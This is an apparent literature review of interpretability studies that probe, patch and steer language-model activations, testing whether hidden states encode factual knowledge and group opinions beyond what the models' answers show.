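Researchers have argued for longer about whether models have factual knowledge that they don't express, and the results depend heavily on the comparison. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports the view that they do. A linear model trained on a language model's hidden states, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text did, particularly for less common statistics. This held for models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before it answers.

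That work partly answers the objection about calibration. A probe trained on other statistics could predict a new statistic more accurately than the text output, without any labelled examples of the new one. A probe trained on figures for large regions could also, in most cases, predict figures for smaller regions more accurately than the text output. A probe that transfers in this way can't simply have learned the typical values of the quantity it predicts. An equivalent test for opinions would train the probe on surveys about the economy and test it on surveys about religion.

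The most instructive paper, *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), reversed its own conclusion. It studied five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers computed a direction by taking the average hidden state for questions followed by correct answers and subtracting the average for the same questions followed by wrong answers. Fifty labelled examples were enough to compute it. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest along this direction. On two sets of factual questions, this method was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than the model's own choice.

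In that comparison, the model's own choice was the answer text with the highest probability after the question. This method, called cloze scoring, doesn't list the options side by side in the prompt. By October 2026, Armstrong and colleagues had revised the paper and retitled it *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The hidden states still scored higher than cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons. But when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model chose one, its best score was higher than that of the hidden states in all 36.

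They name TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, as the exception. In the original version, the hidden states scored between 72 and 81% on it, against 29 to 40% for cloze scoring. Joshi and colleagues pointed out that "no" is often the right answer to these questions. A direction fitted on fifty examples could pick up that pattern, so the higher scores may reflect the questions as much as the model's knowledge. The directions fitted on TruthfulQA and on factual questions were almost unrelated in two of the models, with cosine similarities below 0.15, and a direction from one didn't work on the other.

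Two other studies find that hidden states add little when the baseline is strong. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first predicted a model's errors from information in its output, then added hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, it raised the AUC by only 0.002 and 0.004, although hidden states alone did very well there. Most of the answer could be predicted from the identifier itself, and a predictor that used nothing else reached an AUC of 0.983 for Qwen.

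*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states predict the correctness of a model's answers better than properties of the prompt do. The models' accuracy ranged from 20% to 62% across categories of question, so a predictor could do well from the category alone. Hidden states did 2.4 points better than the strongest prompt-based baseline over all questions and 2.5 points worse on obscure ones, and both differences are within the noise. The paper gives the sensible explanation that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and that the model need not represent this relation.

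Results about facts don't carry over directly to opinions. Training pushes a model that represents the right answer to a factual question to give it, because that answer was often the next token in the training text. But hardly any text trains a model to give the letter A a probability of exactly 0.68 because 68% of Republicans would choose it. A real gap between activations and answers is therefore more plausible for opinion surveys than for facts. Jahanparast and colleagues also used lettered options, so their result doesn't have the weakness that undid the original claim by Armstrong and colleagues. It still lacks a comparison with calibrated answers and with percentages the model states itself, and I expect the 52 to 66% would be considerably smaller with either comparison.

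### Forecasting votes from party directions

One way to avoid the problem of survey labels is to train the probes on something else and use the survey only for testing. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Tokens*, did this for elections in six countries, using the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with Qwen 3 14B.

Their method works on the MLPs. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input:

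MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + ... , where m_i = f(k_i · x)

The value vectors v_i are part of the model's weights, so only the coefficients m_i depend on the input x. If adding a value vector to the stream makes a party's name more likely, the vector's coefficient indicates how strongly a prompt activates that party.

To find such vectors, Ball and colleagues collected the parties' positions from voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, where parties state and explain their views on dozens of short claims. They trained a linear probe for each party to recognise its statements, using layers from 50 to 90% of the way through the network. Each probe scored an F1 above 96% on held-out statements. Within each layer, they then picked the value vectors that pointed unusually close to the probe's direction or its opposite. As a check, they reversed the sign of each vector's contribution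 and kept the vector only if this lowered the probability of the party's name.

Next, they wrote prompts for a large sample of personas that combined age, gender, education, income, employment, political orientation and views on immigration and inequality. The sample matched the share of each attribute in a national election survey, and each persona appeared in ten differently worded prompts. For each prompt, they averaged the coefficients of a party's value vectors, weighted by each vector's similarity to the probe. They then averaged over all personas with the same attribute to estimate how a party's support divides among, for example, age groups. They made the same estimate from the model's next-token probabilities and counted how often the estimate from the value vectors was closer to the survey.

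The value vectors often did better, with the most consistent gains for age, education and employment in the United States and Britain. Demographic attributes did less well in New Zealand, and the results for political opinions varied a lot by country. For most countries, the value vectors did better more often in post-trained models than in base models. Ball and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training moves the output away from real voting patterns. This is consistent with the exaggerated group differences that Grief-Albert and colleagues found.

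The value vectors can win without containing accurate information about voters, because a weak signal can beat an exaggerated one. Suppose three age groups of equal size make up 30, 33 and 37% of a party's voters. If the model's output gives 15, 33 and 52%, it misplaces 15% of the voters. A signal that is identical for every persona gives a third to each group and misplaces about 4%, so it wins with no information about age. Comparing the value vectors with such a signal would show how many of their wins depend on real differences between personas.

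Ball and colleagues suggest using the value vectors when the output spreads its probability widely over an attribute's categories. They fitted the relationship between this spread and the value vectors' advantage mainly to cases where the value vectors were already more accurate than the output probabilities, so it is better evidence of how large the advantage is than of when to expect one. The evidence supports the more modest use they describe, as a complement to output probabilities and surveys.

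### Fitting the average and the group difference separately

Jahanparast and colleagues fitted whole answer distributions, and Ball and colleagues averaged over personas to get group totals. Neither study shows which layers represent the population average and which represent a group's departure from it. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have fitted the two separately at each layer of a base model.

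The analysis would need no new kind of probe. For a question with two options, split a probe's predictions into average and difference in the same way as the survey's answers. The squared error then splits exactly:

mean squared error = (predicted average − true average)² + mean over groups of (predicted difference − true difference)²

The cross term is zero because the differences from the average add up to zero within each question. Researchers could therefore use the predictions of existing probes to draw separate curves across the layers for the average and the differences. This is even simpler with ridge probes, because their weights depend linearly on the values they are fitted to. A probe for the average and a probe for the difference add up exactly to the probe for the whole answer, as long as all three use the same activations and penalty.

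KL divergence gives a threshold for the group information. If a prediction m is the same for every group, then

mean over groups of KL(group, m) = mean over groups of KL(group, average) + KL(average, m)

The first term on the right is the score of a perfect group-blind baseline, which is the lowest score possible for a prediction that ignores the group. A probe that scores below it on new questions must be using information about the group. In the community safety example, with 0.80 for Democrats and 0.68 for Republicans, this baseline is 0.014 bits. A model that answered 0.50 for both would score 0.187 bits. A probe that moved both predictions to the average of 0.74 would cut the divergence by 93% without distinguishing the parties, so even a reduction much larger than 66% could come entirely from predicting the average.

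If the curve for the average levelled off at layer 10 and the curve for the difference at layer 14, that would fit a network that first computes the average opinion and then adjusts it for the persona. If the two curves rose together, that would fit a network that computes the group's answer in one step. Timing alone wouldn't be enough to tell which is right, because the difference is smaller than the average and a probe may not detect it until the signal is stronger in later layers.

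A researcher could also fit the probe for the average on prompts that name groups, then test it on the same questions with no group named. If the probe still predicted the population's answers, the base model would represent the average even when the prompt specifies no author. If it failed, the average might be only something the researcher computes from the model's representations of separate groups.

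## Whether groups are arranged as in surveys, and whether answers use this

A probe can predict a group's answers fairly well by giving every group the population average. Comparing groups with each other avoids this problem. If a model represents how groups differ in opinion, then the more similar two groups' survey answers are, the more similar their activations should be. Robbani measured this pattern in the base model Mistral-7B and then tested whether the model's answers depend on it.

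### Comparing distances in the survey and in the model

The 169 groups are each defined by two attributes, for example Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 30 to 49. They cover six of the 66 possible pairs of attributes in the data. Their answers come from 15 surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel, and every group has at least 30 respondents, with a median of 132. The survey distance between two groups is the Wasserstein distance between their answers, averaged over up to 300 questions that both groups answered.

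For the model, Robbani wrote prompts that state the two attributes and ask no question, in four different wordings. At each of the 1,089 locations, the study took the activation at the last token, averaged it over the wordings and computed a cosine distance for each pair of cells:

distance(A, B) = 1 − (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Fidelity is the rank correlation between the survey distances and the model distances. Here is an invented example with three groups, showing the share of each that agrees with two statements:

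| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Older Democrats | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Older Republicans | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With two options, the Wasserstein distance is just the difference between the shares. Averaging it over the two statements gives the survey column below, next to the distances in two imaginary attention heads:

| Pair | Survey | Head A | Head B |
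|---|---|---|---|
| Young and older Democrats | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Older Democrats and older Republicans | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Young Democrats and older Republicans | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Head A orders the pairs as the survey does, so its fidelity is 1. Head B swaps the two largest distances and scores 0.5. Three pairs have only six possible orders, so an uninformative head would score 1 a sixth of the time. Each real attribute pair has 18 to 33 cells, which gives 153 to 528 distances.

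Fidelity depends only on the order of the distances, so it can be perfect even if the model's groups are all far too close together. Distances also have no direction. If the shares agreeing with the second statement were 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70 instead, every distance in the table would stay the same, but older Republicans would agree most instead of least. A head can therefore have perfect fidelity without indicating which group agrees more with a particular statement.

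Robbani computed fidelity separately for each pair of attributes because pooling the pairs is misleading. The cells' activations in the residual stream nearly all point in the same direction. Removing that shared direction at layer 17 raised the pooled correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered the correlation within each of the three attribute pairs tested.

### Fidelity by attribute

| Attributes | Cells | Best layer of the residual stream | Best head | Best head, held out |
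|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age × party | 18 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education × income | 33 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion × party | 30 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race × party | 28 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race × ideology | 30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race × religion | 30 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The last column corrects for choosing the best of 1,024 heads by scoring the chosen head on wordings or cells that were not used to choose it. In all six rows, the best head also scored higher than the top-scoring head did when the survey data were shuffled. The evidence was weakest for race × religion (p = 0.0155), where the best head scored 0.45 with one prompt wording and 0.16 with another.

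Heads did better than the residual stream in every row, but there were 1,024 heads and only 33 points in the stream, so a high score by luck was more likely among the heads. Robbani applied the same held-out selection to the heads, the stream, and 1,024 random projections of the stream to 128 numbers, the size of a head's output. The heads kept a clear lead for five attribute pairs. For religion × party, they scored 0.44, against 0.17 for the stream and 0.18 for the projections. For education × income, the lead was only 0.54 to 0.51.

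This is probably because the stream sums the output of every head and MLP, which dilutes the signal from a few of them. That is consistent with the success of linear probes on the stream, because a probe can weight the relevant directions and ignore the rest, while a cosine distance includes everything in the vector.

One head, number 16 in layer 11, had significant fidelity for all six attribute pairs, between 0.33 and 0.67. Other heads also contained this information. For the two strongest attribute pairs, 84 to 92% of all heads had a fidelity above 0.3, compared with 5% for race × religion. Fidelity varied modestly with depth. Averaged over all heads, fidelity for age × party was 0.36 in the first quarter of the network, 0.47 in the second and 0.42 in the last two. For race × religion, it kept rising to the last quarter but reached only 0.17.

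### How much the wording explains

Some of this arrangement could arise because the group names are similar, so Robbani measured the names' similarity with a separate text encoder and recomputed the fidelity of head 16 after removing what that similarity predicts. The study also measured fidelity in prompts that go on to ask a survey question, as prompts do when the model has to answer one.

| Attributes | Names alone | Head 16 | Head 16, names removed | Head 16, with a question |
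|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age × party | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Education × income | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Religion × party | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Race × party | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Race × ideology | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Race × religion | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.49 |

The result for education × income looks much weaker. The names alone do almost as well as the head, probably because levels of education and income have a natural order in language. Fidelity for this pair also fell from 0.66 to 0.44 when the survey distances used only questions that every cell had answered. The head has a larger advantage over the names for the three pairs that include party.

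Even there, the head may represent something simple. Suppose there are four age bands and two parties, which makes 28 pairs of cells, 16 of them across party lines. If every cross-party pair disagrees more than any same-party pair, a head that represented only party would have a fidelity of 0.86. There is no reason to expect the text encoder to give party extra weight, so removing the encoder's similarities wouldn't remove this effect. The head would contain real information about opinion, because party divides people more than age does, but it would be far from representing each cell's opinions.

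The last column is the most relevant to whether the arrangement could affect answers. When the prompt contains a question, fidelity drops sharply for five of the six pairs. It rises for race × religion, and the study does not explain why.

Measurement noise doesn't explain the limited fidelity. The highest correlation two noisy measurements can reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The survey distances have a reliability of about 0.99, and those in head 16 have reliabilities between 0.72 and 0.94, so the maximum fidelity is 0.84 to 0.96. Head 16 reaches 39 to 74% of that maximum.

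### Other models and another survey

Robbani repeated the fidelity measurements on Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model from a different family, and found a similar pattern. Held-out fidelity was 0.58 for education × income, 0.56 for religion × party, 0.49 for age × party, and just under 0.40 for both race × party and race × ideology. Race × religion was again the weakest, at 0.29, and was no longer significant. One head again worked across five of the attribute pairs, but it was much deeper in the network, in layer 33 of 36 (92% of the way through, compared with 34% for head 16 in Mistral).

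Two further versions of the Qwen model had extra training to simulate people, including 10 billion tokens of data on human behaviour. Held-out fidelity changed by at most 0.09 between the original model and the last of these versions, and answer accuracy changed by at most 0.03.

All of these distances come from Pew's surveys of Americans. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using distances between 43 countries in the World Values Survey. The correlation between the survey distances and those inside the model was 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.52 for Qwen-3.5-27B. Each country had its own set of everyday scenarios, such as what to do with a gift, so countries may seem close partly because their scenarios are alike. The result still makes it less likely that the correlation is specific to Pew's questions.

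### Changing the whole identity

To test whether answers depend on the group, Robbani first replaced the entire identity in the prompt, as a benchmark for edits inside the network. As with patching, the score is the shift, meaning how much closer the answer moves to the new group's survey result. The shift averaged about 0.004. The model's answers were about 0.37 from the survey on average, so changing the identity removed about 1% of the error. On another set of questions, the model's answers moved by 3.2% of the error.

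These percentages make the effect of identity look smaller than it is. Much of the error probably comes from getting the average answer to a question wrong, which changing the group should not be expected to fix. It is fairer to compare the effect with the real difference between the groups. In the one example Robbani gives, the survey shows an 11-point gap between people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64. The model's answers move by 1.7 points, about 15% of that gap, so the model still severely understates the difference.

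Measuring answers as the probabilities of option letters also matters. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had base models answer in free text, the distances between groups were about 70% as large as among humans. Arif and colleagues found a similar contrast. Naming the country raised the share of answers that fitted its norms by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points in free text, but by only 5.7 to 11.4 points when the model chose between two options. The two-option answers had less room to improve, which may explain part of the difference. Because the way of answering matters, Robbani's conclusion about whether answers use the arrangement of groups is limited to letter probabilities.

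Post-training seems to have made Mistral's averages worse and its group differences a little better. The post-trained version was much further from the survey than the base model, at 0.66 on average. It was slightly more responsive to identity, with its answers moving by 3.9% of the error, and its small differences between groups were more often in the right direction. Its answer for a group was closer to that group's survey result than to another group's in 59 to 75% of pairs, depending on the attributes, compared with 52 to 62% for the base model.

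### Patching one layer at a time

The next experiment edited the network instead of the prompt. Patching one to three heads at the last token had no effect, so Robbani instead patched the token that states the respondent's identity, because every later token can attend to it. The patch replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer with those from another group's prompt. Robbani repeated this at every layer for 12 pairs of groups per attribute pair, using the 20 questions on which the two groups disagreed most.

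The table is ordered by how far a complete change of identity shifts the answer towards the new group's survey result. Layer 11 has its own column because it was chosen from the fidelity results before this sweep. The last column gives the result for the best of the 32 layers, corrected for having searched all of them.

| Attributes | Fidelity | Shift from changing the whole identity | p, layer 11 | p, best layer |
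|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education × income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Race × ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.0020 | 0.066 |
| Age × party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 | 0.27 |
| Race × party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Race × religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Religion × party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

No result at a best layer is significant after the correction. At layer 11, only race × ideology meets the threshold of 0.0042 for the 12 tests at fixed layers. That patch had a reliable but tiny effect. It achieved 42% of the effect of changing the whole identity, which is a shift of about 0.007.

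Robbani concludes that fidelity doesn't determine use, because the clearest effect is for attributes with low fidelity, while the most faithful ones show none that survives correction. The table supports this less strongly than it appears to. In the bottom three rows, even a complete change of identity shifts the answer by only 0.002 to 0.003, so a patch had almost no shift to reproduce. Only the other three attribute pairs could have shown an effect. Race × ideology shows one, age × party shows a hint of one, and education × income shows no sign of one.

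The argument then depends heavily on education × income, whose high fidelity is largely due to the wording and falls to 0.10 once the prompt contains a question. With a question present, the other two informative pairs have fidelities of 0.39 (age × party) and 0.24 (race × ideology). Of the three, education × income was the only pair for which the patch showed no sign of an effect. Three cases can't establish a link between fidelity and use, but they don't show the two diverging either. Across all six pairs, Robbani found a correlation of 0.03 between use at layer 11 and fidelity with a question present, but with six points a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

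Patching a single layer could also miss real use of information about the group, because other layers could supply the same information. Heads in most layers seem to carry it for age × party and education × income. Patching layers 11 and 18 together for age × party hardly changed the result, which is some evidence against such backup. Nobody has tried this for education × income, or run these patches on any model but Mistral-7B.

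The study's most consistent effect was that, for race × religion, patching head 16 of layer 11 alone moved the answers away from the new group's survey result on average. In all 12 pairs, it did worse than patching a random head. A patch with the same numbers in shuffled order changed the answers twice as much, but not in any consistent direction. So the head's output influences answers, but not in the way its fidelity would suggest.

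### What a probe recovers beyond the average

Robbani also fitted ridge probes to predict each cell's answers, at layer 1, at layer 11 and at head 16 alone. The test used 250 questions per attribute pair, and the probe always predicted a cell that was absent from its training data. For age × party, these were the average distances from the survey:

| Prediction | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 0.300 |
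| Model's own answer, confidence adjusted | 0.298 |
| Probe | 0.211 |
| Group-blind baseline | 0.133 |

The probe was about 30% closer to the survey than the model's own answer. Adjusting the answer's confidence made almost no difference, so overconfidence can't explain the probe's advantage in this base model, though a preference for certain letters still could. The baseline was 56% closer. It also did better for education × income, by 0.135 to 0.234, and for the other four attribute pairs.

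The probe was trained on the other cells' answers to the same questions, so it could have come close to the baseline just by identifying each question and returning that question's average answer. It did worse than the baseline, so it didn't do even this very well.

Robbani then checked whether the predictions ranked the cells correctly on each question, as information about groups should allow. Because the survey is noisy, a perfect prediction would have a correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 with the survey's order. The correlation was 0.02 to 0.07 for the probe on all of layer 11 and −0.05 to 0.07 for the probe on head 16. It was 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers, so the probes recovered no more of the groups' order than the model already expresses.

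This is consistent with a fidelity of 0.6, because fidelity summarises hundreds of questions and doesn't capture the direction of differences between groups. A head can place Democrats far from Republicans without indicating which group is more likely to agree that their community is safe.

Predictions for individuals have the same problem. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a person's answers correlated more strongly with everyone else's average answer to each question (0.415) than with the predictions of a language model given that person's profile (0.350). *Population Fidelity* reports that when models fail to reproduce the structure of group differences, the structure is usually missing rather than reversed. The match was zero or negative in 30 of its 164 test runs, and the correlation in those runs was never below −0.026.

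These results weaken the claim that a model's middle layers hold the opinions of particular groups, because the improvement Jahanparast and colleagues found could come mostly from better averages. A probe that put the groups in the right order on individual questions would be much stronger evidence.

Robbani's result was negative, but Robbani fitted no probes beyond layer 11, and Jahanparast and colleagues found that probes improve between layers 10 and 15. Information about how groups differ on a question may become readable a few layers after layer 11, once the model has combined the group with the question. Robbani's cells were also small, which makes their differences harder to learn than those between the 22 broad groups that Jahanparast and colleagues used.

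### Why steering looks stronger than patching

Other researchers have changed a model's opinions by steering, which seems at odds with shifts of less than 0.01. Their scores measure different things:

| Study | Edit | What the score compares the result with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahanparast and colleagues | Group features at 5 to 25 times natural strength, layers 9–18 | The model's own answer for the target group | 0.44 on average, about a quarter of the way |
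| Robbani | All heads of layer 11 at natural strength | The target group's survey answers | Shift of 0.007, or 42% of the effect of changing the identity |
| Tam | Party direction added at layer 18 | The tone and content of generated text | Clearly partisan text, though not always the intended opinion |

The patch did at least as well as the steering when each is measured against changing the identity in the prompt. The numbers in the first two rows look so different because even a complete change of identity barely brings the model's answers closer to the survey, so an edit that imitates this change can't do much better. The comparison is rough, since the 42% is for the attribute pair with the clearest effect and counts only movement towards the survey.

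The results disagree on education and income. Jahanparast and colleagues found them the easiest attributes to steer, while the patches in Mistral had no reliable effect on education × income at any layer. The number of layers edited could explain this, since editing ten leaves fewer layers to compensate than editing one. The strength of the edit could also explain it, although when Robbani multiplied the patch by five, the answers moved away from the survey for all three attribute pairs tested. Amplifying a raw activation increases everything in it, while a sparse autoencoder lets researchers amplify a few chosen features.

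An edit can improve the match with a survey without moving groups in the right direction. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) steered four post-trained models as they answered the World Values Survey. For each attribute value, such as a level of education, they averaged the activations over responses written as someone with that value, subtracted the average for all values of the attribute, and added the result to the model's activations as it answered. They also added random noise to make members of a group differ, and gave each prompt in a randomly chosen language. The answers became more varied, and their KL divergence from the survey fell.

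Some of that gain could come simply from making the answers more varied. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement, but every simulated person agrees. Flipping a random 40% of the simulated answers would reproduce the 60/40 split exactly without showing which people disagree. The study by Wang and colleagues is therefore good evidence that edits can correct answers that are too uniform, but weaker evidence that the added vectors contain each group's opinions.

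### Separation between personas and disagreement between people

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, measured distances between personas using models' answers rather than their activations. They selected pairs of human groups that disagree strongly, had models answer as each group, and correlated the distances between the human groups with the distances between the models' versions of them. If models preserved human disagreement, the correlations would be strongly positive.

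| Model | Political opinions | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 72B, base | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | −0.26 | −0.30 |

In a third task, rating the appeal of websites, the correlations ranged from −0.37 for GPT-4o to 0.10 for the post-trained Llama. All of these correlations are hard to interpret because they cover only pairs that disagree strongly. These pairs differ little in how much they disagree, so noise strongly affects their order. A wider range of pairs might give a clearer positive correlation, but the narrow range doesn't explain why some correlations are clearly negative. The two Llama values for political opinions are also identical to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different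 models and may be an error.

The same study measured distances in the activations of the last layer, averaged over each persona's answers to a fixed set of questions. As the personas gained more attributes, they moved closer together:

| Model | Age and gender only | Five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 3.60 |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 |
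| Qwen 72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 5.90 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 6.43 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this collapse and conclude that post-training makes it worse. But when personas have five attributes, the distances between them are similar in base and post-trained models. The distances shrink more in post-trained models because they start out much larger for simple personas. Similarly, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models' answers exaggerated the differences between groups described by a single attribute.

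A model could place personas with many attributes close together and still arrange them correctly. For example, halving every distance between groups would leave their order, and so their fidelity, unchanged. No one has yet measured fidelity for personas with more than two attributes.

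## How a persona's adjustment combines with the rest of the representation

Democrats agree with some survey statements more than the public does and with others less, so a model answering as a Democrat can't raise or lower every answer by the same amount. Before it answers, it has to combine information about the persona with information about the statement. There are three main accounts of how it does this.

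The simplest is an offset. The persona adds the same vector to the activation, whatever the question:

h(persona, question) = h(question) + v(persona)

In the second account, personas share a scale. One direction w in the activations stands for something like how favourable an item is, and the persona changes where each item falls on it:

score(persona, item) = w · h(persona, item)

In the third, the persona rearranges the relations among concepts, so that "liberal" points towards "good" for one persona and towards "bad" for another.

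An offset makes the strictest predictions. Subtracting one activation from another under the same persona cancels the offset v, so any direction measured as a difference, such as good minus bad, should be the same for every persona. The scores of a fixed probe should all move by the same amount, w · v. Suppose a probe for agreement gives a score of 0 to both a statement in favour of higher taxes on the rich and one in favour of less immigration. To match a Democrat's answers, the first score must go up and the second must go down, but an offset moves both in the same direction. An offset alone therefore can't represent a group's opinions, though later layers could turn it into something that does.

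If personas share a scale, a probe fitted on one persona's choices should predict another's, even when the two have opposite preferences. If personas rearrange concepts, the angle between two concepts' directions should vary by persona, and so should the side effects of steering along either direction.

### Adding a persona to a task

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested the offset account on prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as Karl Marx recommending a book. Each test needs four prompts: one with both parts, one with only the persona, one with only the task, and a baseline in which "a thoughtful person" gives advice about a difficult decision. If the two parts add up, then

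activation for both = persona only + task only − baseline

Xu ran the prompt with both parts, replaced its activation at one token and layer with this predicted sum, and measured the KL divergence between the altered and unaltered predictions over the next ten tokens. These are the medians for the post-trained Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, over twelve combinations of persona and task:

| Layer | Depth | Replaced at the last prompt token | Replaced at the first generated token |
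|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23% | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.033 | 0.005 |
| 14 | 54% | 0.371 | 0.049 |
| 18 | 69% | 1.371 | |

The sum works almost perfectly in early layers but progressively worse after the middle layers. Two small post-trained Qwen models showed a similar pattern, as did 48 combinations with longer persona descriptions.

The low values are weaker evidence than they look, because replacing an activation is also harmless if the network makes little use of it, and later layers could still read the persona's description in the prompt. Another test suggests that this matters. Xu counted how many of 24 generated texts contained a term typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer. There were 16 without any edit, 14 with the predicted sum inserted at layer 14, and 15 with the persona's part subtracted from the activation instead. Subtracting the persona's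 part lowered the count no more than inserting the sum did, so the test can't show that the sum was right. Only deleting the persona's description from the prompt had a large effect, reducing the count to one.

The directions of the vectors are more informative. At layer 14, the change that persona and task produced together had a median cosine similarity of 0.874 with the sum of their separate changes. This is close, but at that cosine even the best scaling of the sum leaves 49% of the actual change's length unexplained (√(1 − 0.874²) = 0.49).

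Xu also tried to replace the persona's description with a vector. With a generic persona in the prompt, the KL divergence from the full persona's output was 3.05. Inserting the predicted sum at the last prompt token lowered it to 2.84, and inserting it at several layers at once lowered it to 2.81 at best. Even the true activation from the full prompt only lowered it to 2.64, so the failure has little to do with whether persona and task combine additively. Xu's explanation is that each new token attends to the persona's description again, so a change at one token can't replace the information later tokens would get from the description. A single-letter survey answer needs no later tokens, so an offset might work better there than in Xu's longer texts.

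### From the persona's name to the answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced how information about a persona moves through a model. They told the post-trained Llama 3.2 1B to answer multiple-choice exam questions as, for example, a good student, a bad student or an Asian student, changing only one token of the prompt between personas. They then chose questions that the model answered correctly as one persona and incorrectly as another, and patched activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

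In the 16-layer model, the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. In the first MLP, patching only the persona's token worked nearly as well as patching every token. None of the early MLPs affected the answer directly, so their influence must have passed through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs add meaning to the persona's token and that middle attention layers carry this meaning to the answer. In support of this, several heads that attended strongly to words for race attended to the persona's token much less when the researchers patched the MLPs with activations from a persona such as "good student".

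The effects on answers were tiny to begin with, as negative descriptions of the student lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.3 percentage points on average relative to positive ones. The researchers also chose questions on which the persona changed the answer, so they probably selected near ties, where a small edit can change the answer.

If larger models work the same way, Robbani's attention-head patches at the identity token may have missed part of the mechanism, because they left the first MLP's output there unchanged.

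### How the offset grows with evidence

A prompt often implies a persona gradually instead of naming it. In Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, the offset then becomes a weighted average. A task vector is the average activation for one hidden source of text minus the average for all sources, and the activation at any point is roughly

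h = overall average + sum over sources of weight × task vector + a part for the current token

The weights are positive and sum to one. In small transformers trained on three artificial sources, such as loaded dice, the weights closely followed p(type | text) in the mixture formula, the probability of each source given the text so far. Setting the weights directly moved the network's predictions towards the corresponding mixture. For dice, the KL divergence from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

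Yan and colleagues looked for the same pattern with personas in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt listed up to 128 statements by one of three personas and ended with "Another statement about myself:". At layer 6 of 32, the weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. The three weights have to sum to one, so they show only which of the three personas the activation resembled most, and a persona outside the three might also have fitted. The researchers didn't intervene on these weights, so the only evidence that such weights control anything comes from the small transformers.

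Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, had measured the behaviour that goes with this. They gave post-trained models up to 128 examples of a persona's yes-or-no answers, such as a psychopath's, while steering the model towards or away from the persona. The two influences added up on the scale of log odds:

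log odds of the persona's answer = constant + b × steering strength + c × (number of examples)^(1 − α)

This formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it. The formula also explains why a small push can seem to have a sudden, large effect. Raising the log odds by 2 increases the probability from 2% to 12% if the log odds start at −4, but from 12% to 50% if they start at −2.

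In these data, the persona would answer yes to half of the statements and no to the rest. A vector that only made "yes" more likely would have made answers match the persona more often on the first half and less often on the second. Steering raised the share of answers that matched the persona, so later layers must have combined the added vector with the content of each statement.

In the small transformers that Yan and colleagues studied, this kind of combination develops with depth. They split the variation explained by the source and the current token into a part for each and a part for their interaction. For dice, where the next roll doesn't depend on the last one, the interaction made up about 0.4% of this variation in the final layer. For Markov chains, where each source has its own rule for what follows each token, the interaction's share rose from under 0.1% in the first layer to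 51% in the last. Opinions are more like the Markov chains, since what a persona implies for the answer depends on the question.

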